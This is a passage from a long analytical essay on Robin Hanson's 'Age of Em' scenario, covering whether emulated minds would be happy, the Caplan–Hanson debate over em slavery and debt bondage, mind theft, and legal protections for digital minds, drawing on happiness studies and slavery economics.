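The bigger danger for a slow retiree is that the world may change early in its retirement. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of clock time. An em running at one thousandth of human speed would experience two years as about 17.5 hours, so the era might end before the retiree's first day does.

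War could end an em's retirement early. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them. A retirement home might also neglect its residents or break its promises. A dispute that took a month to settle would last 43 minutes for a slow-running retiree, who would have little chance to respond. Hanson compares retired ems to ghosts, which are all around but know little of what is happening and can hardly affect it. Their best protection is that workers would depend on the same laws and financial system, and would expect to retire themselves.

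### Compared with a poor human worker

A reviewer at Bayesian Investor objects that most ems in this scenario are too comfortable to need charity. They would escape much of what makes poverty painful for humans, but they could also face dangers that no human does, such as mind theft, in which someone steals a copy of an em and runs it. They also might not control their own copying. Caplan argues at Econlib (2016) that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies would wake up in.

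| | Poor human worker today | Working em | How firmly this follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | A common risk, especially without work | None, since virtual food costs almost nothing | Firmly, from having no biological body |
| Illness | Often means lost pay as well as suffering | No bodily illness, but mental illness and perhaps computer viruses | Firmly for bodily illness |
| Pain | From injury, disease and hard physical work | No severe pain unless someone inflicts it | Depends on who controls the hardware |
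| Housing | Often cramped or unsafe | Beautiful virtual rooms, on hardware that the em must keep paying for | Firmly, from cheap virtual reality and low wages |
| Leisure | Varies, but often little | About 12 hours a day including sleep, or almost none for a spur | Long hours follow from low wages, but 12 is a guess |
| Privacy | Little space of one's own, but private thoughts | Constant recording, and perhaps colleagues who can read its feelings | Mostly a guess |
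| Security | Crime, accidents and job loss | No violence in virtual reality and frequent backups, but job loss, war and mind theft | Backups follow from cheap storage, but the risk of war is a guess |
| Children | Most people can have them, at great expense | Very few raise a child, though many have copies | Fairly firmly, since a trained copy costs far less |
| Control over one's copies | Not an issue, since nobody can copy a human | Anything from a full veto to no say at all | Depends on the law |

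## Can poor, hard-working ems be happy?

Hanson expects most ems to be happy, even though they would be poor and spend most of their waking lives at work. He gives his reasons in *The Age of Em* and in posts on his blog, and they come to four claims:

1. Poverty need not bring an em hunger, sickness or pain.
2. Productive people tend to be happier than others.
3. Employers would copy people who like their work.
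4. Most people in history were poor, yet valued their lives.

Research on humans suggests that he is mostly right about low pay but too confident about the work itself. Ems' happiness would depend a lot on which people employers copy and how much control the copies keep over their daily work.

### A life spent making sushi

Hanson's best example is a real person, Jiro Ono, the chef in a well-known documentary. At 85, Ono had been making sushi for more than 70 years and preferred to work all day, every day of the year. In his review of *Jiro Dreams of Sushi* (2012), Roger Ebert notes that the film shows no hobbies or amusements, and that the only sign of a wife is that Ono has sons. Ebert wonders whether it is enough to find work you love and do it all your life. In *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he has seen nobody describe the film as the tragedy of a wasted life.

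He then changes Jiro's life one step at a time. Suppose Jiro gives his sushi away, and has food and warmth but few luxuries. He is at the restaurant all day anyway, so being poor would make little difference to him. Now suppose someone with the same skill and dedication makes plywood. The work has less prestige, but he is still the best in the world at it. Then suppose everyone else improves until he is only average. If he is as absorbed in the work as before, it seems odd that losing his rank could make his life not worth living. Finally, Hanson asks about a world with trillions of copies of a few hundred such workaholics, all earning close to subsistence but warm and fed.

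Hanson's steps are fairly persuasive about money and prestige, but he never takes away Jiro's control over his work. Jiro runs his own restaurant, decides what to improve, and could close it whenever he likes. An em with the same skills might do the same work to meet someone else's quota, on hardware it doesn't own. A person could accept all of the steps and still doubt that Jiro would enjoy working that way.

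### How much does low pay hurt?

Among people who have enough to eat, income affects happiness less than one might expect. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) analysed data from 33,391 employed Americans who reported how they felt when prompted on their phones at random moments. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between households with incomes of $15,000 a year and those with $250,000.

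As Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Pritchard On Liberal Happiness* also stresses, happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. If that pattern held at very low wages, an em lawyer whose wage fell from 40 an hour to 1 would lose between six and seven happiness points. This extrapolates far beyond the American data, but it gives a sense of scale.

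Differences between countries are much larger. In recent editions of the World Happiness Report, people in Finland rate their lives at about 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people in Afghanistan at less than 2. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) argues that very poor people enjoy life less than others, since surveys show that they think so themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Re Re Re Pritchard On Liberal Happiness* estimates that quadrupling a country's income raises happiness by about three times as much as American happiness fell from before the pandemic to the worst of the lockdowns. However, poor countries also have more disease and often more violence, so these gaps overstate the harm that low pay would do to an em.

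The economist Kelsey O'Connor defends the Easterlin Paradox, which holds that richer people and countries are happier at any given time, but countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run do not become happier faster. Other economists dispute this. If it is true, one likely reason is that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. That would support Hanson's argument, quoted at Econlib, that poverty is less humiliating when almost everyone is poor.

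Ems would still have richer people to compare themselves with, including fast bosses and human shareholders. The first ems would also remember being humans at the top of their professions. An em that grew up in the em economy would have lower expectations and might hardly notice its poverty.

The most encouraging evidence for Hanson comes from communities with very little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith et al., 2024) reports on interviews with 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites worldwide. Most sites had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was still 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites it was above 8, about as high as in Scandinavia.

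This shows that a person can be satisfied with life on very little money, but not that they can be while working for wages twelve hours a day. People in these communities often get much of what they need from the land and from relatives, and many decide for themselves when to work. The sites are also not a random sample of poor communities, and people in different cultures may use a ten-point scale differently.

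It also matters what the surveys measure. In a presentation on her research, the economist Carol Graham reported that people in Afghanistan were as happy as Latin Americans and 20% more likely than Cubans to smile in a given day. She attributes this to people's apparent ability to adapt to almost anything, including bad health and crime. Afghanistan's dismal scores in the World Happiness Report are more recent, and the country has changed, but those scores also measure something different, which is how people rate their lives as a whole. A hedonist like Bentham would care more about the smiles, while a desire theorist would care more about the life ratings, on which poor people do worse.

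### The poor of the past

Hanson's post *Poor Folks Do Smile* is about people who lived before anyone ran surveys. Readers in the discussion at Overcoming Bias quote him as writing that "lives of continuous torture, where they'd rather be dead, were rare". He also asked why so many rich people are horrified by a future full of poor ones.

Part of the answer may be that people are bad at guessing how others feel. Mother Jones' *Are we too pessimistic about happiness* (2019) describes a survey in which people in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots would say they were happy. In the United States, 90% said they were happy, but the average guess was 50%. Americans who misjudge their compatriots this badly are probably no better at judging the happiness of a medieval farmer or an em. The article also notes that people who say they are happy may be lying or deluding themselves.

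One reader of Hanson's post argued that rich people associate poverty with suffering because poverty today kills thousands of people a day through hunger and leaves hundreds of millions malnourished. The reader considered this a good reason to worry about poor humans, but not about poor ems, which cannot starve.

Hanson points out in his book that almost all humans earned close to subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan replies at Econlib that no middle-class parent would feel better to hear that their child would share the fate of almost every animal that ever lived. This is true, but the parent is comparing poverty with a comfortable life rather than, as Hanson does, with no life at all.

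There is little evidence for the historical claim. Cold Takes' *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times* finds the claim that hunter-gatherers had exceptional mental health very thinly sourced, and the same would be true of most claims about how peasants felt. Most peasants plausibly found life worth living, but hardly anyone would infer from this that they flourished.

### Which harms need a body?

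Poverty and overwork do much of their damage through the body. Poor people go hungry, live in damp rooms and catch diseases. In a 2021 analysis for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, Pega and colleagues estimated that working at least 55 hours a week, rather than 35 to 40, raises the risk of a stroke by 35%. An em has no arteries to damage, and its virtual body can be kept warm and fed at almost no cost, so Hanson's first claim is largely right.

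It is less clear that employers would want to remove every bad feeling. Hanson himself suggested, in a line that a reader quotes at Overcoming Bias, that ems might need to feel "hunger, pain, desire, and deep frustration, because such things are useful to feel". Hunger has no obvious use in an office, but frustration makes a worker drop an approach that isn't working. Boredom and worry are useful in similar ways, and they originate in the brain rather than the stomach.

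Other harms come from the way people work. One is job strain, which combines high demands with little control over how to meet them. *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression* (Madsen et al., 2017) reviewed six published studies that followed about 27,000 workers over time. Workers under job strain were 77% more likely to become clinically depressed. In 14 further datasets, which covered about 120,000 workers and had not been used in published work on this question, the increase was 27%. The smaller number is probably closer to the truth, because journals tend to prefer striking results. Some workers may also have judged their jobs more negatively because they were already becoming depressed.

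Long working hours seem to raise the risk of depressive symptoms only modestly on average. *Long working hours and depressive symptoms* (Virtanen et al., 2018) combined data on 189,729 people in 35 countries. Those who worked at least 55 hours a week had 14% higher odds of developing symptoms than those who worked normal hours. The increase was 50% in Asia, but there was none in North America. Long hours therefore don't make everyone miserable, and the effect probably depends on why people work them and what happens if they refuse. But an em that worked twelve hours every day would work 84 hours a week, and few people in these studies came close to that.

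Shorter hours seem to help. Fan and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that tried a four-day week without cutting pay. Burnout fell by a little under half a point on a five-point scale, while staff at 12 comparison companies showed no such improvement. The companies had volunteered and the workers knew what the trial was for, so the true effect may be smaller. Much of the benefit was associated with better sleep and less fatigue. A spur that starts rested and ends before it tires would avoid much of the harm from long hours, but an em that works an ordinary day would not.

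Poverty also causes worry. *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor* (Haushofer and Shapiro, 2016) describes an experiment in which a charity gave several hundred dollars each to randomly chosen poor households in rural Kenya. Recipients' happiness rose by 0.16 standard deviations and their stress fell by 0.26. The experiment can't separate the relief of eating better from that of having savings, and only the second would matter to an em. But an em on subsistence wages would have good reasons to worry, because it must keep paying for its hardware and could lose its job to a slightly cheaper rival. If Hanson is right that clans would insure their members, an em in a strong clan might feel safer than a poor human does. An em without such a clan could be miserable even if its virtual surroundings were pleasant.

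### Do happy people work better?

Hanson claims that productive people are happier. If he is right, employers who copy productive people will tend to get happy ems, even if happiness isn't what makes them productive. If happiness does improve people's work, employers also have a reason to keep ems happy after copying them.

Job satisfaction and job performance are moderately correlated. Judge and colleagues (2001), in *The job satisfaction–job performance relationship*, combined 312 samples totaling 54,417 workers and estimated a correlation of 0.30 after correcting for measurement error. Their analysis covered job satisfaction, which isn't the same as general happiness.

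Happiness also appears to make people more productive. In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Oswald, Proto and Sgroi ran experiments with more than 700 people. Some watched a comedy clip or received snacks, then everyone spent ten minutes adding up numbers for pay. Those cheered up by the clip or snacks got about 12% more done. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023), Bellet, De Neve and Ward found a similar effect among sales staff at British Telecom's 11 call centres, whom they surveyed every week for six months. To isolate the effect of happiness on sales, they used the local weather, which affected the mood of the staff but not of customers elsewhere in the country. A one-point rise in happiness increased weekly sales by about 12%, with no increase in working hours.

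Good moods wear off, and a cheerful voice helps more with selling broadband than with drafting contracts. But em employers, unlike British Telecom, could put one em in a good mood, save a copy at that moment, and start a million spurs from it. The comedy clip would cost almost nothing per worker, and each spur might finish its task before the mood faded.

Employers would pay for happiness only up to a limit. If a happier em gets 12% more done, it is worth spending up to 12% more on that em. Pleasant scenery would easily fall within that limit, but three extra hours of leisure a day probably would not, unless the em worked much faster as a result.

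Some productive people are not happy. The introduction to *The Age of Em* describes typical ems as "focused workaholics" who love their jobs, but psychologists generally use "workaholic" for people who feel compelled to work, whether or not they enjoy it. *All Work and No Play?* (Clark et al., 2016), a review of the research, found that workaholism was linked to burnout, stress and worse mental health. Compulsion and enjoyment can both lead people to work long hours, and an employer who looks only at output would copy either kind of worker.

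At Overcoming Bias, a reader of the Jiro post goes further, arguing that a ruthless company would prefer ems who think of deletion as a horrible death, because they would work extremely hard to avoid it. Hanson, replying to a similar point from Caplan at Econlib, says that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that fear is not what drives them. He is probably right about creative work with colleagues, but fear might work well enough for dull, easily measured tasks, particularly if the em couldn't leave.

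### Copying a thousand people out of eight billion

Most of these studies describe average people, and ems would not be average. If employers copied the thousand most productive people out of eight billion, even a weak link between productivity and happiness could make a large difference to how happy ems would be.

Suppose productivity and happiness both follow a bell curve. The thousand most productive people would be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. If the correlation between the two traits is r, these people's average happiness would be about 5.3 × r standard deviations above the mean.

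| Correlation (r) | Average happiness of the thousand, in standard deviations above the human mean | Clans less happy than the average human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | About 300 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | About 140 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | About 50 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the typical clan would be happier than about 19 out of 20 people. This is a strong point in Hanson's favour, and it holds even if happiness doesn't make people more productive. But some clans would still be unhappy, and one with a useful skill could have billions of members.

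The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays the same at the extremes, where nobody has measured it. It may not hold for the people Hanson has in mind, whom he compares to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Some such people presumably succeeded because they were never satisfied. Others love winning, and might hate being one of a million identical workers with no one left to beat. One reader of the Jiro post replies that everyone can feel superior to others if they value different things. Rival teams of ems might do this, as boys did in a famous summer-camp experiment, where one group was proud of being tough and the other of being pious.

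Employers could run an em in a job for a subjective year and copy it only if it thrived, which would be a better guide than correlations found in humans. If employers chose the robot-like workers Caplan expects, the ems would probably be content, but they would differ so much from ordinary people that we could learn little about them from surveys of ordinary people. Engineers might also learn to make ems content directly by tweaking their minds.

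Selection would continue after the scan, which makes it harder to judge how ems are doing. In Hanson's scenario, employers may replace an em that becomes depressed or lovesick with a version saved before the trouble started, rather than try to cure it. Suppose 100 copies out of 1,000 become depressed during a month, and their employer replaces them all with earlier versions. A survey on the first of the next month would find 1,000 cheerful ems, none of whom would remember the 100 bad months that had occurred.

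### After a hundred years at the same desk

An em that loves its job on the day of its scan may not love it decades later. In *The Relationship Between Employee Job Change and Job Satisfaction*, Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005) followed high-level managers for five years. Satisfaction jumped when a manager moved to a new job, then declined as the novelty wore off. The sushi chef Jiro Ono shows that a person can love one narrow kind of work for 70 years, but we rarely hear about the apprentices who got bored and left. Hanson expects some ems to be most productive at a subjective age of a few centuries, which is longer than any human has held a job.

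Boredom would be a much smaller problem for spurs. If an em is keen to start work at nine on a Monday, every spur copied at that moment will be keen too. An employer can keep making equally keen copies for as long as the skill is in demand. So if an em likes the job when it is copied, its spurs will almost certainly like it too, but an em that works a whole career is much less certain to keep liking it.

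Spurs cause a different problem because the ems who survive remember an unrepresentative sample of what happened. Hanson's plumber remembers working two hours a day, but 1,000 copies do the job each day, so work makes up about 99% of the hours they all live through. Hanson is probably right that such an em would look back on a pleasant, leisurely life and be grateful for it. But whether the copies had good lives depends almost entirely on what the work felt like, and the survivor remembers only a thousandth of that work.

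### Does going on living show that life is good?

One could try to avoid this guesswork by giving every em the right to end its life painlessly at any time. An em that carried on would then show that it preferred its life to nothing, and we should believe it because it knows its own life better than any outsider does. Hanson's remark that few people in the past would "rather be dead" relies on a similar test. In Overcoming Bias' *On Disowning Descendants*, he urges readers to look at the em era from its residents' point of view before condemning it.

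The argument has some force, because outsiders do misjudge other people's happiness, and a right to leave would protect ems from the worst lives. But an em might carry on with a life not worth living for several reasons.

Humans evolved to fear death, and they cling to life even when they are miserable. An em would inherit this fear. Hanson can reply that ems would fear the end of a single copy much less than humans fear death, especially if other copies carried on. The less an em fears ending, the more we can learn about its happiness from its decision to continue. But if employers picked fearful ems because they worked harder, we would learn very little.

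A participant in the *Poor Folks Do Smile* discussion argues that we should ask whether people would prefer never to have been born, not whether they would rather be dead. An em with friends and a half-finished project has reasons to stay alive that it would not have had if nobody had created it. The choice to stay alive also concerns only the future, so after ten terrible years an em might sensibly keep living for the sake of a comfortable retirement, even if its life as a whole would contain more bad than good.

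The Prindle Institute notes that a sick person who doesn't want to die may choose euthanasia to spare their family time and money. Ems who want to die could instead face pressure to keep living, from a team that depends on them or a clan worried about its reputation or an unpaid loan. Private interviews and a waiting period would help, as they do for patients, but an em whose colleagues can read its feelings might struggle to keep any decision private.

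Selection could end suicide among ems without making their lives any better. If two clans are equally miserable, but members of one end their lives when things get bad enough while members of the other put up with anything, the second clan will soon fill all the jobs and nobody will use the right to suicide. Hanson's own account of low wages depends on a similar process, in which the ems that accept the hardest lives leave the most copies. He could answer that people who put up with hardship often do so because they enjoy being alive. Some surely do, but an observer who saw only that they carried on could not tell them from the ones who merely endure.

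If an em ends itself on Friday to refuse further work, its employer can start the version it saved on Monday, which doesn't yet want to die. The employer loses four days of work, but the job continues. To prevent this, an em would also need the right to delete its saved copies. But the Monday version might want to live, and it isn't obvious that the Friday version should decide for it.

Requiring employers to publish how often copies ended themselves could partly solve this last problem. If 1% of a clan's members in some job did so every week, the clan could see this and refuse to supply any more. No human has such good information before taking a job. The requirement would work only if clans cared more about their members than about the income, and if someone could check the figures.

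If ems had a right to suicide and many used it, something would be badly wrong. If hardly any did, we couldn't conclude that they were happy, because the reason might be fear, loyalty or a long process of selection rather than joy. We would learn more from the method Killingsworth and colleagues used, with an auditor asking ems at random moments how they felt and keeping the answers from their employers. The auditor would have to include depressed copies before anyone replaced them, and spurs in their last hour of work.

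## Would ems be free or owned?

An employer that owned its ems could keep auditors away from them, so their happiness depends partly on whether they could refuse work, resign or complain. Large-scale slavery would probably be unprofitable if ems earned little more than their upkeep and worked better when willing. But either assumption could be wrong, and anyone who held a single captive em could copy it without limit. Caplan and Hanson debated this in a series of blog posts in 2016.

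### Caplan's case for docile slaves

Caplan began in June, at Econlib, by asking why the employers in *The Age of Em*, who could copy anyone, wouldn't pick humble, uncomplaining people with hardly any personal life. He also asked why they wouldn't threaten the copies with pain. Hanson had written that employers today almost never hurt their workers, which suggests that pain is a poor motivator in modern jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if they were hurt. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution.

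Hanson answered that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity. In a second post at Econlib, Caplan attributed this to the camps being meant to crush enemies rather than produce things. He also argued that slave owners in the past often offered rewards as well as punishments because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone whose output fell below that of the top tenth would have to kill nine slaves out of ten. Ems would come from a few well-known people, so their owners could set quotas much more accurately.

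In July, Caplan set out the whole argument in five steps:

1. Most humans would not see ems as human, so their laws would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.
3. Without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of their abilities.
4. Employers could end this ignorance by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives and seeing what they achieved. They could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for doing worse.
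5. Little would change later, because employers would have bred ems for docility and need not fear a revolt.

He concluded that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks ems would feel no more than paper in a shredder does. Anyone who accepts his forecast but thinks ems would probably be conscious should find that future horrifying.

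The first step in Caplan's argument, that people will treat ems much like videogame characters, looks weak. He points to *Twilight Zone* episodes in which sympathy vanishes once a character turns out to be a machine, but the first ems would have spouses and old colleagues who knew their voices. A reader at Econlib added that ems could beg for their lives and contact their local representatives. People might not sympathize with the millionth copy of a stranger, however, so sympathy would protect early ems better than later ones.

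### Volunteers and difficult jobs

Hanson first answered that employers would need volunteers. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or be killed against their will. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* adds that these people would be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. They would have a lot to lose and could insist on good terms.

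Good terms for the first ems might not protect later ones. A dying volunteer has less to lose than a healthy one. A reader at Overcoming Bias noted that if a later scanning method left the original person alive, someone who didn't regard the copy as himself would have less reason to care what happened to it. Hanson concedes that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay the same.

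His second answer was that coercion works badly for complicated jobs. Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable* describes the boss of a galley. If he can watch each rower, he can whip anyone who slackens. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrives, he will often punish crews for delays caused by bad weather. Suppose rowing hard raises the chance of arriving on time from 50% to 55%. A boss who whips late crews will then whip 45 of every 100 crews that row hard and 50 of every 100 that don't, so crews have little reason to row hard.

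Hanson thinks most em jobs would be like this. Caplan's test would measure an em's ability, but the employer still couldn't tell whether a negotiation failed because the em was lazy or because the client had already decided. The employer could have several copies attempt the same task and compare the results, but copies of one resentful person might all slack in the same way. Angry workers also find ways to do damage that nobody can trace, and the threat of pain makes it harder to think.

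Ems' speed would make them harder to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, compared ems to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. A human owner who checked on a kilo-em once a day would leave it alone for almost three subjective years at a time. The owner could appoint other ems as overseers, but would then have to keep the overseers loyal.

Caplan thinks docile ems would solve these problems, since an owner wouldn't need to spend anything on frightening them. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, that docility would matter that much only if slaves rebelled often and at great cost, and that employers would then do better to hire free ems. He also argued that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that docility tends to go with neuroticism, which makes people less productive.

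Docile people ask for less pay, as a reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out, so his evidence about top earners would leave out some who produce a great deal. Another reader replied that rival employers would bid for such people until their pay caught up. Such bidding would probably close large pay gaps, but small ones could last, especially if docile people rarely change jobs.

Much of Hanson's book depends on this point. Caplan checked statements from five random pages and judged 80% of them wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted Caplan's verdicts again and put the share judged wrong at 63%. It would have been 31% if Caplan had accepted that ems would have ordinary human personalities.

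### When does owning a worker pay?

Hanson's third answer was that slaves would earn their owners very little. The reasoning goes back to Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), which tries to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 but serfs a century later. Russia had conquered huge areas of good land, and peasants were leaving the centre to farm it. Landowners competed for those who remained, which pushed up wages until little was left for the landowners. The government needed these landowners as soldiers, so it gradually took away the peasants' right to move. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three.

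Conversely, when population grows until wages reach subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble. Owning people becomes pointless, and in Domar's words the slaves "become free provided they stay poor". Hanson expects the same for ems, since copying would make their labour abundant.

Domar also stated the owner's choice as a formula. Let P be what a worker produces and W what the worker costs, with f for free and s for slave. An owner who cares only about profit will free his slaves only if

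P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

Freedom has to raise output by more than it raises labour costs. Suppose an em costs 1 an hour to run, guarding a slave costs another 0.1, and a free em's wage equals its output. The table shows the owner's hourly profit per slave if slaves produce 10% less than free ems, and if fear makes them produce 20% more.

| Free em's wage | Profit if a slave produces 10% less | Profit if a slave produces 20% more |
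|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

When wages are high, slavery is profitable even if slaves work badly, so Hanson warns that minimum wages and limits on copying would tempt employers to run hidden slaves. At subsistence wages, slavery is profitable only if coercion raises output, and even then the profit is small.

A small profit could still have drastic effects, because slave owners can make copies too. In the last column, they would keep adding slaves until the wage fell to about 0.92. Free ems cost 1 to run, so they could no longer cover their upkeep, and slaves would take over the market. If slaves produced 10% less, free ems would drive out the slave owners instead. Low wages therefore make the outcome very sensitive to which kind of worker produces more for its cost, but they don't by themselves make slavery unprofitable.

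Wages might also stay somewhat above subsistence. According to Hanson, ems would usually fill jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. Part of that margin would pay for rest and training, which a slave would also need, but an owner might be able to keep the remainder. Nobody would have a commercial reason to own an em if AI did the same work for less.

Domar admitted that economics alone couldn't predict serfdom. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return, and he had to explain this mainly by politics. The economic historians Klein and Ogilvie tested his idea on Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals help shape serfdom but politics can matter too. Low wages would weaken the case for owning ems, but governments would still have to decide whether to allow it.

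### Did pain make slaves productive?

Hanson read up on the economics of slavery during the dispute and concluded in *The Future of Slavery* that societies had come nowhere near enslaving everyone. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected several of his claims in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, when the share actually ranged from about 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. He had also suggested that only 1–2% of slave babies had white fathers, but when Black interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10% reported a white father.

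The first correction weakens Hanson's claim that slaves were usually a minority, although no one disputes that most people in history were free. The second matters because it shows that an owner with complete power over someone can use it for purposes unrelated to output, as slave owners did when they fathered these children.

Another correction bears directly on ems. Hanson wondered why Southern owners rarely let slaves buy their freedom on credit and work off the debt. He suggested that either credit markets failed or complete control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen cites research showing that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed slave purchases. That makes the second explanation, which Hanson already preferred, more likely. So Hanson and Caplan agree that the threat of pain can raise output when the work is simple and easy to measure.

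Even this is hard to show. The historian Edward Baptist argued that planters raised the productivity of cotton picking by torturing slaves more intensely or more effectively. Hansen (2015), in *Burnard and Baptist on the History of Slavery*, sets out and criticises his reasoning. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *Plant breeding, not working slaves harder, drove cotton productivity gains*, attributes the rise over the 60 years before the Civil War to new varieties of cotton. If so, growing cruelty did not cause the growth in output. But slaves might still have picked less if nobody had threatened them, and we can't work out how much less from the effect of better plants.

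Rewards did not make slavery benign. The economist Chris Blattman (2014) discussed unpublished records of whippings and cotton picking on one plantation. He accepted that rewards can replace some violence, but said that an owner who offers better food or pay is still only trying to enslave people more profitably.

The evidence on intellectual work is almost entirely anecdotal. A reader at Overcoming Bias recalled Solzhenitsyn's account of imprisoned Soviet scientists, who were rather unproductive. The reader contrasted them with scientists outside the camps, who had as much freedom and status as their country offered. This weakens Caplan's main example, because the bomb's designers may have worked for privileges as well as out of fear. A builder who commented at Econlib had employed a prisoner on work release and found him more productive once he was free.

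Hanson's argument seems stronger for most skilled work, and Caplan's for simple tasks that someone can check. Hanson concedes that complete control might be efficient for some em jobs. But an em economy would probably automate the simplest tasks first, leaving fewer jobs where fear would motivate workers well.

### Debt instead of ownership

Hanson thinks debt would usually serve employers better than slavery. *The Future of Slavery* describes several ways of controlling workers, from direct threats of pain to loans that workers must repay but that leave them otherwise free. He estimates that about 0.3% of people today are slaves, mostly in debt bondage. He adds that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves.

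By this standard, many ems might be only partly free. A new copy could owe its employer for the hardware it ran on, and a million other ems could have the same skills. Russian serfdom grew partly out of similar debts. The historian Kliuchevsky, whose work inspired Domar's model, thought peasants were kept from leaving mainly by debts to landlords that they had no hope of repaying.

One reader at Overcoming Bias argued that an em is a slave if its host would delete it for not working, because the host would be killing it, whereas nobody kills a lazy man who starves. Hanson's best reply is that a free em could run more slowly instead of being deleted. That makes the right to slow down, and enough money to use it, an important part of an em's freedom.

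### Cruelty that costs almost nothing

Human slave owners had to coerce each slave separately, but an em's owner could train one em under constant punishment and then copy it, as a reader of *The Future of Slavery* suggested. The copies would remember the punishment, so the owner could threaten them without ever carrying out the threat. If the training cost $10 million and the owner made a billion copies, it would add one cent to the cost of each. Much of Hanson's argument relies on coercion being expensive, and this method could remove almost all of that expense.

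The owner wouldn't need to gain much from each copy. A profit of 0.01 an hour from each of a billion slaves would bring in 10 million an hour. The owner might make them all miserable for an advantage that hardly showed up in economic statistics.

Hanson notes that slave populations in the past usually shrank unless wars supplied new captives, because raising children took too long to be worth the cost. Ems have no childhood, so this limit would not apply to them. He concedes that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive em, its copies could fill every slave job. His argument about willing volunteers therefore holds only if nobody ever enslaves an unwilling em.

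Some captors wouldn't care about profit, so low wages wouldn't deter them. A reader of Caplan's July post imagined a religious group that obtains a copy of someone it considers a sinner and runs the copy in a simulated hell.

### Mind theft

Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, because a thief could torture the stolen copy, force it to work or extract its secrets. Bostrom and Shulman write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

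Mind theft would be harder to detect than kidnapping because the original em remains in place and may never learn that it was copied. The thief can keep the stolen copy in a space no larger than a computer and control everything it sees, so it can't escape. Even if the police found a stolen kilo-em after a week, it would have spent 19 subjective years in captivity. They could free that copy, but the thief might have others elsewhere.

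A thief could turn any backup of an em into a captive. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or 144 times in a twelve-hour working day. Keeping fewer backups would reduce the risk of theft but make an em more likely to lose its memories in an accident such as a fire.

The usual protections for bodies, such as locked doors, witnesses and the chance to run away, would do little for an em, which would depend on secure computers. Hanson suggests operating systems with a core that has been proved secure, and programs that can reach only the data they need. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) found that publishing the software for brain emulation would make the technology safer if such security is possible, but could make it more dangerous if computers are bound to be insecure. They tentatively favoured openness.

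Theft could also happen on the scale of a war. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an army that massacres a human population destroys most of what the country could produce. But an attacker that hacked a country of ems could capture its economy intact by enslaving the ems, or by killing them and running its own ems on the same hardware.

### What the law would have to protect

Legislators might have to act before anyone knows whether ems are conscious. In the meantime, they could protect ems by following Sandberg's rule of giving emulations the benefit of the doubt.

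The first is consent. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. For ems, this would have to include consent to being copied. If an em agreed to be copied a thousand times, all thousand copies would remember agreeing, but some might regret it within hours.

Requiring consent also fails to protect ems if one person will agree to anything. If 999 clans refused a cruel contract and one accepted, that clan could fill every job with copies who had all consented. Bostrom and Shulman foresee this "enormous exploited underclass" and advise against making minds that would probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist. To prevent this, the law would have to set minimum conditions that no em could sign away.

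To be free, an em would also need to control the file that contains its mind and every backup. Giving the original em ownership of its copies would not free them, because the original would become their master. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies might instead hold some rights jointly, such as the right to sell a skill they all share.

If police freed a million stolen copies and each got a vote, criminals could change elections by stealing minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally produced copies to remove this incentive. The limit would be unfair to the copies, who did nothing wrong.

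An em couldn't leave its computer on its own, so a right to stop working would have to require its host to send its file elsewhere and delete the versions left behind. Somebody would also have to pay to run it there. At the prices in Alexander's retirement example, $10 would keep it running very slowly forever. Employers could deposit that sum whenever they made a long-lived copy. For a spur, the deposit would be nearly 900 times the cost of an hour's work, so employers would resist extending the right to spurs.

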